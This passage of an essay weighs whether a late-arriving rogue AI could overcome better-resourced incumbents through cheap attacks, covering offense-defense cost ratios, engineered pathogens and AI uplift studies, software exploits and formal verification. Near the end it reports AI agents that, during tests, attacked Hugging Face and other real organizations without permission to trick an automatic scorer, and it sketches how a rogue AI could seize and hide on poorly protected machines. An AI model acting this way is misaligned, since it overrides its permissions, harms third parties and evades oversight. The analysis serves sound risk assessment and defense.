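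Most real defenses are shared up to a point. A hardened cockpit door works against any number of hijackers who need to get into the cockpit, but does little about a bomb in the cabin. The incumbents' costs therefore depend on how many *kinds* of attack they must defend against. The example understates these costs because it lets the incumbents defend only against the ten attacks the AI actually mounts, which they would not know in advance. If the AI could choose among thirty kinds of attack, each needing its own $100 billion defense, full protection would cost $3 trillion even though the AI can afford only ten attempts. The incumbents could save money by waiting to see what the AI does, but they would then suffer the first attack of each kind, which may be tolerable for theft but not for an attack that only has to succeed once.

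The example is also unfair to the incumbents, who may not need all ten defenses if they catch the AI after its first attempt.

The incumbents may run out of time before they run out of money. If the shared defense takes two years to install and the AI attacks once a month, all ten attacks arrive in the first year, while the incumbents still have $900 billion unspent. Aviation security measures have been slow to arrive even when they were cheap. US regulators gave airlines until April 2003, 19 months after the September 11 attacks, to fit hardened cockpit doors on more than 6,000 planes. A secondary barrier protects the cockpit while that door is open. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that requiring these barriers on the whole US passenger fleet of about 5,900 aircraft would cost roughly $71 million, or $12,000 per plane. The rule then in place was due to cover only new aircraft,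 starting in the summer of 2025, almost 24 years after the attacks.

Aligned AIs could speed up design work and paperwork, and a rich defender can hire more installers. But if everything on both sides becomes ten times faster except one defensive step, such as a month of human approval, the attacker can fit ten times as many attempts into that month. Such approval delays would hurt the incumbents more than a rogue AI, which doesn't answer to people as they do.

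### More than one balance

The discussion so far treats attack as a single activity that is equally hard in every case. According to a 2026 essay on defensive technology, each combination of opponents, objective and circumstances has its own offense-defense balance. Improving one balance can worsen another. For example, a country that seals its borders against invasion might encourage a biological attack by an enemy that had held back for fear that the disease would spread home.

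Each side can attack as well as defend, which matters especially for a rogue AI that arrives late. The cost ratio compares the AI's attacks with the incumbents' defenses, but leaves out what the incumbents would have to spend to attack the AI. If they could find its servers and switch them off for $1 billion, they would have little reason to buy a $100 billion shield, whatever the cost ratio. The incumbents could therefore win even if defense were hopelessly expensive, provided they found the AI in time.

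Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) similarly argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. But they think attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it can't settle the bypass argument. Premise 1 needs only one kind of attack with a high enough cost ratio, so it could be true even if defense were cheaper almost everywhere.

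### Tabarrok's claim that the balance rarely changes

Even if there are many balances, they might all be fairly stable. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little historical evidence that new technology causes large shifts. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and neither hackers nor defenders have gained a decisive advantage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. Armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air raids between 1400 and 2013, yet deaths in war per person show almost no long-run trend, though they varied enormously from year to year. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance, but allows that some threshold might be close.

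Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agreed that the question is a crux for how pessimistic to be about defending humanity against misaligned AI. The data on war deaths are the weakest part of the evidence. In the formal model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a large advantage for attack makes war likely but also smaller, quicker and less damaging, and the worst wars happen when the advantage is intermediate. If that is right, a large change in the balance could barely change the death rate, or could change it in an unexpected direction. A commenter on Cullen's essay suggested that a flat global average could also hide a change from scattered local wars to wars that everyone fights at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the world total.

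The balance for conquest has also shifted in some well-known cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the usual explanation for the slaughter of the First World War, that European leaders had not understood how much machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. Another objection is that wars between humans are a poor guide, because the winner nearly always wants the land to remain habitable, and a rogue AI might not care about that.

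The figures on hacking and biology are better evidence, since these are the fields where people most expected cheap technology to help attackers. They count against the idea that attackers automatically gain whenever a tool gets cheaper. But the number of attacks depends on both the cost of attacking and how many people want to attack, and few people have wanted to start a plague. Attacks could therefore be rare even if attacking is much cheaper than defending, because nobody has yet exploited the difference.

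Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the stability is that every attacker must also defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier both helps and hurts attackers. This explanation fits a rogue AI that wants lasting control, because it would have to protect its conquests from incumbents with the same weapons. It fits much less well for an AI that wants only destruction, which needs to protect itself only until it strikes.

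## Engineered pathogens

A contagious disease is the most plausible example of an attack that costs far more to stop than to mount, because once the attacker has caused the first infections, the victims spread the disease through ordinary contact with other people. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes a report by Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, that lists four advantages attackers have over defenders in biology. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Making a pathogen costs much less than defending against it. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans, and an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also retry after a failure, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

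The only advantage they see for defenders is better access to money, equipment and open science, and they think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. But it is enormous if the incumbents hold 99% of the world's resources.

### What an attack costs

According to the same summary's rough estimates, synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions. If the attack costs $500,000 and the defense costs $5 billion, the defense costs 10,000 times as much.

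The $500,000 figure is almost certainly too low for a whole attack, because it covers only successful laboratory work and leaves out the building, trained staff, secrecy and failures. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had all of these expenses in the early 1990s. Estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion, and its members included trained scientists. Its chemical weapons program, usually estimated to have cost about $30 million, killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cost of its biological program is much less certain, but if it was a third as much, Aum spent $10 million on a program that, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody.

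Aum had plenty of money but understood too little about the organisms it was growing. Its members cultivated harmless strains without recognizing them as harmless. Aum's failure is only one case, but it offers little reassurance, because the expert knowledge Aum lacked is what an AI could most easily supply.

### How much AI helps people in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, which took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots, which ran without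 their usual safety filters. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. It did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

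With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The work was also easier than a real attacker's, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' chatbot conversations and notebooks to identify another, which is that the chatbots gave bad advice. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt,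 which puts the success rate at 41%. Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that looked like poor laboratory skills, although some of those who went wrong at the planning step might have failed later anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

That makes the trial a poor guide to current models, and it is slow to repeat. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

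Studies done entirely on computers show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but they did worse than the AI models working alone.

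The most detailed figures on people who already have training come from AI developers. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology project. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would have made the project fail. Twelve biologists using the new model made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for ten biologists using an older one. The best plan still contained two errors. In five runs without a human partner, the model averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the biologists who used it. Anthropic pointed out that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out.

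In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists judged how much the same model would help someone plan a catastrophic attack. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained that the model tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones, sounded equally confident about facts and guesses, and elaborated on bad ideas without objecting to them.

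Newer models have the same weakness in judgment, though they save more time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures, and is not convinced that this kind of test will catch the change in advance.

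The companies do not treat these results as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with *known* biological and chemical weapons, according to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed its risk assessment. The remaining dispute is whether models can replace the rare experts who could develop new weapons. MCNAIR wants outside organizations to help answer that question with new tests and independent assessments.

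In all of these studies, a model helps a person. A rogue AI that appears after aligned AIs have spread through the economy would probably be more capable than any of the models studied, in which case lack of knowledge would be its smallest problem.

### What an AI without hands would need

A rogue AI running on stolen servers cannot handle a test tube. It would need human helpers, an automated laboratory, or both.

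Automated laboratories have improved quickly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. People still built and configured it, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals.

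Somebody must also decide what to do when an experiment fails, which happens often in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories. The agents received the evidence that the scientists had at the time and had to propose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, which suggests that better training could close much of this gap.

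The physical needs are harder to meet. The AI would require premises, equipment, deliveries and maintenance, and many of the suppliers would be incumbents or would use incumbent AIs to check their customers, for example by screening DNA orders. The AI could pay for all this with stolen money and lie to its helpers about the purpose of the work. But any helper might make a mistake, become suspicious or call the police, and a helper skilled enough to be useful is also more likely to understand what the project is for.

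There is disagreement about how much skill the helpers need. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection. Experts may also be available. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. Anthropic noticed and blocked those conversations. A rogue AI would not block such conversations, but it would have to find these kinds of scientists while the incumbents were also looking for them.

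Physical requirements therefore raise the price of an attack well above $500,000. At least until laboratories can run without people, a serious attempt seems more likely to cost $10 million or more, in the range of what Aum spent.

### What the defenses cost

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Nearly half of that was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and worse mental health. The figure shows how much a country should be willing to pay to avoid a similar pandemic, but it isn't included in the cost ratio because it measures damage.

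The main defenses are far cheaper. In the table below, the prices for respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter air) and air cleaning are assumptions meant only to give the right order of magnitude. The other two rows follow a 2021 White House pandemic plan.

| Defense | How the estimate works | Rough cost for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | A $30 reusable respirator for each of 160 million workers | $5 billion |
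| Cleaner indoor air | $1 to $5 per square foot for 97 billion square feet of commercial buildings | $97 billion to $485 billion |
| Early detection | Part of the 2021 plan | A few billion dollars |
| Fast vaccines | Part of the 2021 plan, over seven to ten years | $24 billion |

The total is between about $130 billion and $520 billion, or 1% to 3% of what Cutler and Summers estimated COVID-19 would cost. Most of it is for air cleaning. Running costs would be extra, but cleaner air would also prevent a lot of colds and flu.

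The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so protecting everyone might cost four times as much as protecting the United States alone, or $500 billion to $2 trillion. The ratio between the costs of defense and attack depends mostly on what we count as part of the attack.

| Cost of the attack | Cost ratio if defense costs $500 billion | Cost ratio if defense costs $2 trillion |
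|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (successful laboratory work only) | 1 million | 4 million |
| $10 million (a program on the scale guessed for Aum's) | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| $100 million (a large program with many failures) | 5,000 | 20,000 |

Even the lowest of these ratios is far above 99 to 1, so premise 1 looks true for pathogens. But the incumbents wouldn't have to pay again for each attack, because a filter removes any kind of particle from the air and a good respirator works against any airborne disease. Two trillion dollars is less than 2% of one year's world output, so a civilization with aligned AI could afford to spend it once, even if the rogue AI could afford a hundred attempts.

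Unlike the general defenses, a vaccine usually protects against only one disease or a few close relatives. At $1 billion each, vaccines for all 1,500 known human pathogens would cost $1.5 trillion and might still fail against an engineered variant. It makes more sense to fund the ability to produce a new vaccine quickly and use the general defenses to slow the disease in the meantime.

The incumbents might not buy these things. The 2021 plan would have cost $65 billion in all, less than half a percent of the estimated loss from a pandemic that was still going on, and Congress never fully funded it. That is good evidence for premise 2, at least for a world run the way ours was in 2021.

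### Buterin's eighteenfold reduction

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggested that the general defenses could cut transmission by these amounts: 4-fold from better air, another 3-fold from people learning at once that they were infected and staying away from others, and 1.5-fold from a modest boost to the immune defenses of the nose, throat and lungs. If the three effects are independent, together they would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5).

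A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of people whom one infected person infects on average when nobody has any protection. An outbreak grows if the actual number, R, stays above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Estimates of R0 for the most contagious airborne diseases run from about 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring even these down to about 1 or lower, which is why Buterin thought that no existing airborne disease could keep spreading.

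This assumes that the defenses are everywhere. Suppose instead that they cover a share *f* of the contacts through which the disease could spread. The uncovered contacts transmit as before, and the covered ones transmit one eighteenth as much, so

R = R0 × (1 − *f* + *f*/18)

The next table uses an R0 of 3, roughly that of the first strain of COVID-19. Its last column shows what happens if testing fails and only cleaner air and stronger immunity are left, which together cut transmission 6-fold.

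| Share of contacts covered | R with all three defenses | R without testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Half coverage slows the outbreak a great deal but does not stop it. In the tenth round of transmission, one initial case leads to about 100 new infections with half coverage (R = 1.6), compared with about 59,000 without the defenses (R = 3). The incumbents could use the extra time to make a vaccine. To stop the outbreak, the three defenses together must cover at least 71% of contacts if R0 is 3, 88% if it is 6, and 97% if it is 12.

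The formula assumes that each contact has all three defenses or none, but R is lower when the defenses are spread across more contacts. If each defense independently covers 80% of contacts, most contacts have at least two defenses and R falls to 0.4, compared with 0.7 under the formula.

Other omissions are less comforting. The formula assumes that uncovered contacts are spread evenly through the population, but they would probably cluster in poor countries, crowded homes and communities that refuse the equipment. If the uncovered people mostly meet one another, R among them stays close to 3 however well protected everyone else is. The formula also ignores how many people the attacker infects at the start. When R is 0.73, each initial case leads to an average of 3.75 infections, including itself, so an attack that infected 10,000 people directly would end with about 37,500 cases. That would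 be a disaster, but the outbreak would not grow far beyond its starting size. The formula doesn't account for how deadly the disease is, and it leaves out diseases that spread through water, food, insects or animals.

R0 and the factor of 18 both depend on the disease, and an intelligent attacker would prefer one that the defenses handle badly. Testing looks like the weakest of the three defenses, because the common kind of test finds only genetic sequences that scientists already know. Buterin's proposal depends on more advanced methods that can detect new ones. The third column of the table, where 80% coverage only just holds the outbreak steady, is therefore a sensible basis for planning.

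An attacker could also go after the defenses themselves. Buterin's argument requires that the hostile AI not control local physical security authorities, not be able to hack every region's defenses at once, and not control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He was answering a scenario in which the attacker is the most powerful AI in the world. All three conditions are easier to meet when the attacker is a latecomer and the most powerful AIs are on the other side. He also answered doubts about installation by arguing that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. That argument is stronger here because the strongest AIs would be installing the defenses.

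Buterin expected a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even with all of these measures in place. He claimed only that such an attack would be unlikely to wipe people out cleanly.

### Mirror bacteria

Buterin conceded that his estimate does not cover mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had once hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognize such bacteria, and that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might not limit their numbers. They called on governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support it.

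The defenses discussed above might do little against mirror life. Cleaner air and quick testing interrupt spread between people, but a bacterium that could live in soil and water would not need an infected person to reach a new victim. Strengthening the immune system helps only if it can recognize the pathogen. Buterin replied that mirror life could not produce a sudden victory and that it is clearer how to defend against it, but he did not describe the defense.

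The same scientists thought in 2024 that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. A late rogue AI with few resources would be unlikely to make them first, and the incumbents could work on countermeasures such as new antibiotics without creating the bacteria. If those countermeasures failed, the cost ratio would have no upper limit, because no amount of spending would buy a defense. The incumbents could then use their money only to prevent anyone from making the bacteria.

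## Software exploits

A late rogue AI would need human helpers or an automated laboratory to make a pathogen, but it could attack software from the servers it already runs on. Hacking is also the most obvious way to get the money and computing power that other attacks require, so the AI would probably try it first.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner doesn't want. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is a change to the program that removes it. Programmers only have to write a patch once, but everyone who uses the program has to install it. The delay before they do is the *patch gap*. Computers are especially exposed during this gap, because attackers can learn from the published patch that there was a flaw and roughly where it was.

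Slow patching was tolerable for a long time because attackers were slow too. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 publicly known flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant. A company that installed its patches within three weeks was usually early enough.

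### What each step costs in 2026

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws the organizers had planted. The systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

Since then, AI models have found many flaws that nobody planted. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. That is around $500 per flaw, though many of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

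Exploits for known flaws are also cheap. Xiao and colleagues gave the same model 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows, and it built eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest took 5.7 hours. Even a fairly quick system for updating Windows takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers and doesn't force them to restart until day 11. According to Axios, some open-source models were finding flaws about as well by June 2026, so a rogue AI would not need to steal a secret model to have this ability.

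Fixing flaws has not sped up nearly as much. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its effort to secure important software, reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some open-source maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Some of the other reports may be false alarms, since the company sent more than 3,000 of them without an outside check. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings from the model that they reviewed. More than 30,000 others were still waiting for review.

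Much of this delay comes from how people organize the work. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, while companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic. VulnCheck, a security company, compared Anthropic's figures with public records and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that separate searchers find some of the same flaws, which would make Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws too favorable to attackers.

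Getting everyone to install the patches is the most expensive step. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. If each costs $150,000 a year, the bank is spending $150 million a year on them. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggest that rushed patches are breaking things.

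Most organizations were falling behind on patching even before this flood. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes a Verizon study of how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws that the US government lists because attackers are known to use them. In 2025 the organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish patching one rose from 32 days to 43.

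To see how these costs combine, suppose a program on 10 million computers has one flaw. The assumed costs are two weeks of a programmer's time at $4,000 a week to write the patch, and $10 per computer to test and install it by hand or one cent per computer to do so automatically.

| Step | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | $500 | $500 |
| Build the exploit or write the patch | $2,000 | $8,000 |
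| Install the patch by hand | – | $100 million |
| Install the patch automatically | – | $100,000 |

The cost ratio is about 40,000 if people install the patch by hand and about 43 if computers install it automatically. Updates usually contain many patches, so the cost of installing an update is spread across them. If an update installed by hand contains a hundred patches, the ratio falls to about 400.

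These ratios are probably too high, because a real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid notice. Nobody knows how much that adds to the attacker's costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions that published estimates of the cost of offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude.

Premise 1 of the bypass argument therefore looks true for software that people update by hand, but doubtful for software that updates automatically. The incumbents can probably afford to patch both kinds. At the prices in the table, patching all 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 would cost about $11 billion with automatic updates, or $100 billion by hand in batches of a hundred. Most flaws affect far fewer than 10 million computers, so the true cost should be lower. By comparison, the world was expected to spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. The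 incumbents' main difficulty is speed, since an attacker can build an exploit in an afternoon and many of its targets will stay unpatched for weeks.

### Where defenders lead, and who stays exposed

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, and found the field too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. Several of the defensive arguments are unusually strong against a late rogue AI. Defenders design their networks, can observe what happens on them, can add computing power where they need it, and outnumber attackers. These advantages all grow with resources. For example, incumbents with 99% of the world's computing power could have AIs read the activity logs of every important network all day, which would be far too much work for human staff.

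Another advantage on Lohn's list, that attacks take time, is shrinking now that a model can build an exploit in hours.

Resources help defenders less against some of the attackers' advantages. Attackers choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. Defenders have more bureaucracy, and they need their systems to be reliable. A bank may lose a day's business if a patch crashes its computers, while an attacker loses only one attempt when an exploit crashes. The bank therefore has a good reason to test patches before installing them, which leaves its systems vulnerable for longer. Aligned AIs could shorten the testing by trying each patch on copies of the bank's systems.

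Lohn's lists include the claims that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defense. Both can be true, because an attacker can choose any one of millions of organizations but may then have to get past several separate defenses.

That choice of target makes the worst-defended organizations important. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.

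Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of a hacker's time and brings in $1,000 on average, nobody motivated by money will bother. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to spend more on security, but probably only after suffering serious damage.

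This is good evidence for premise 2, that the incumbents won't close off every cheap attack in time. The incumbents' total wealth protects a small firm only if someone spends part of it on that firm's security. The problem should be smaller in a world where aligned AIs are everywhere, because a firm that can't afford a security team might get an AI one included with its software. But some machines would remain hard to protect. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial equipment often have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on one supplier for updates.

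### Proving that software is safe

*Formal verification* can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, whereas patching removes them one at a time. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact description of what the program must or must never do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would take the defender directly to the stage where no flaws remain.

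Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the computer), took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs cheaper. Language models often make things up, but that does little harm here because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, and the model then tries again.

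That prediction has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many other programs reuse). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Claude proved something much narrower than the seL4 proof, which showed that the kernel behaves as its specification says, so it would be a mistake to count this as 123 times the seL4 result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, and show that these will not crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. A program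 that uses a library in some other way could still have a flaw. A program that never crashes could also have a logical mistake, such as letting a customer read someone else's account.

AI can prove deeper properties too. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents to prove key security properties of the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One is that the people in a conversation can be sure who they are talking to. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and users have to trust that these are right. If a specification leaves out something important, the proof will leave it out too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard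 part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

A proof about software can't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password or talking an employee into helping. If the incumbents made their programs nearly flawless, a rogue AI would presumably focus on people instead.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders will be able to fix flaws before releasing new code, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". A rogue AI that appears late might miss the most dangerous years. How much this helps depends on how quickly people replace old software. If hospitals and factories are still using programs from 2020 when the rogue AI arrives, part of the transition will still be going on.

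### NotPetya and the cost of recovery

NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in June 2017, is the best-known example of a cheap digital attack that did great damage. It made computers unusable by scrambling their data, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Nobody has published what the attack cost to mount, but if it was $1 million, the damage ratio was 10,000. The cost ratio was probably much lower for many victims, because Microsoft had released a free patch for one of the flaws 15 weeks earlier. But the patch alone would not have protected every victim, because NotPetya could also spread within a network in other ways.

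The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the worst affected. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Staff worked by hand in the meantime, and shipping volume fell by only about 20%. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk was also lucky. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the attack destroyed every copy of some essential network data except one, on a server in Ghana that was offline because of a power cut. The incumbents could get the same protection on purpose by keeping several offline copies of anything important. Offline copies are cheap and protect against any attack that destroys data, including attacks that use unknown flaws. However, a patient attacker could corrupt the data slowly, so that the backups are already damaged when somebody notices.

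NotPetya's ten billion dollars in damage was about 0.01% of the world's output in 2017. To reach Bostrom's economic threshold for civilizational devastation, an attacker would have to do roughly 4,000 times as much damage every year for over a decade. A better attack could do more damage than NotPetya, especially if it hit many essential companies at once, but it would also have to keep them from recovering.

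### AI agents that attacked without permission

Human hackers released NotPetya on purpose. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that some AI agents will attack real organizations without being told to, which had been unclear until then.

The larger one was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they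 could trick it. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers but found little that helped them cheat, and activity fell as their runs ended.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is a tiny minority of a varied population, whereas these agents came from only a few models, and nearly all of those that learned of the attack joined it. This supports the earlier suspicion that copies of an AI tend to go wrong together.

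The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents trying to complete a test took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, though the behavior had begun three days earlier.

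Neither incident shows how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and some of the agents wrongly believed that their task could not be solved by permitted means. Anthropic found four similar incidents in its records, all in tests where Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was accidentally connected to the internet. The company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Attacks of this kind therefore seem to be rare outside badly designed tests.

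In both July incidents the agents were trying to get a result on an assigned task, and there is no sign that they were trying to survive, spread or gain lasting power. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can attack without permission, and that hundreds can cooperate in doing so, as they did at Hugging Face. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would plan a long campaign against the incumbents.

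### What a rogue AI could gain from hacking

Computing power is the easiest thing for a rogue AI to gain. Trailing-edge organizations own many poorly protected machines, and an AI that spread across them could run more copies of itself and be harder to remove. But owners who noticed could disconnect or wipe their machines, so the AI would have to stay hidden to keep them.

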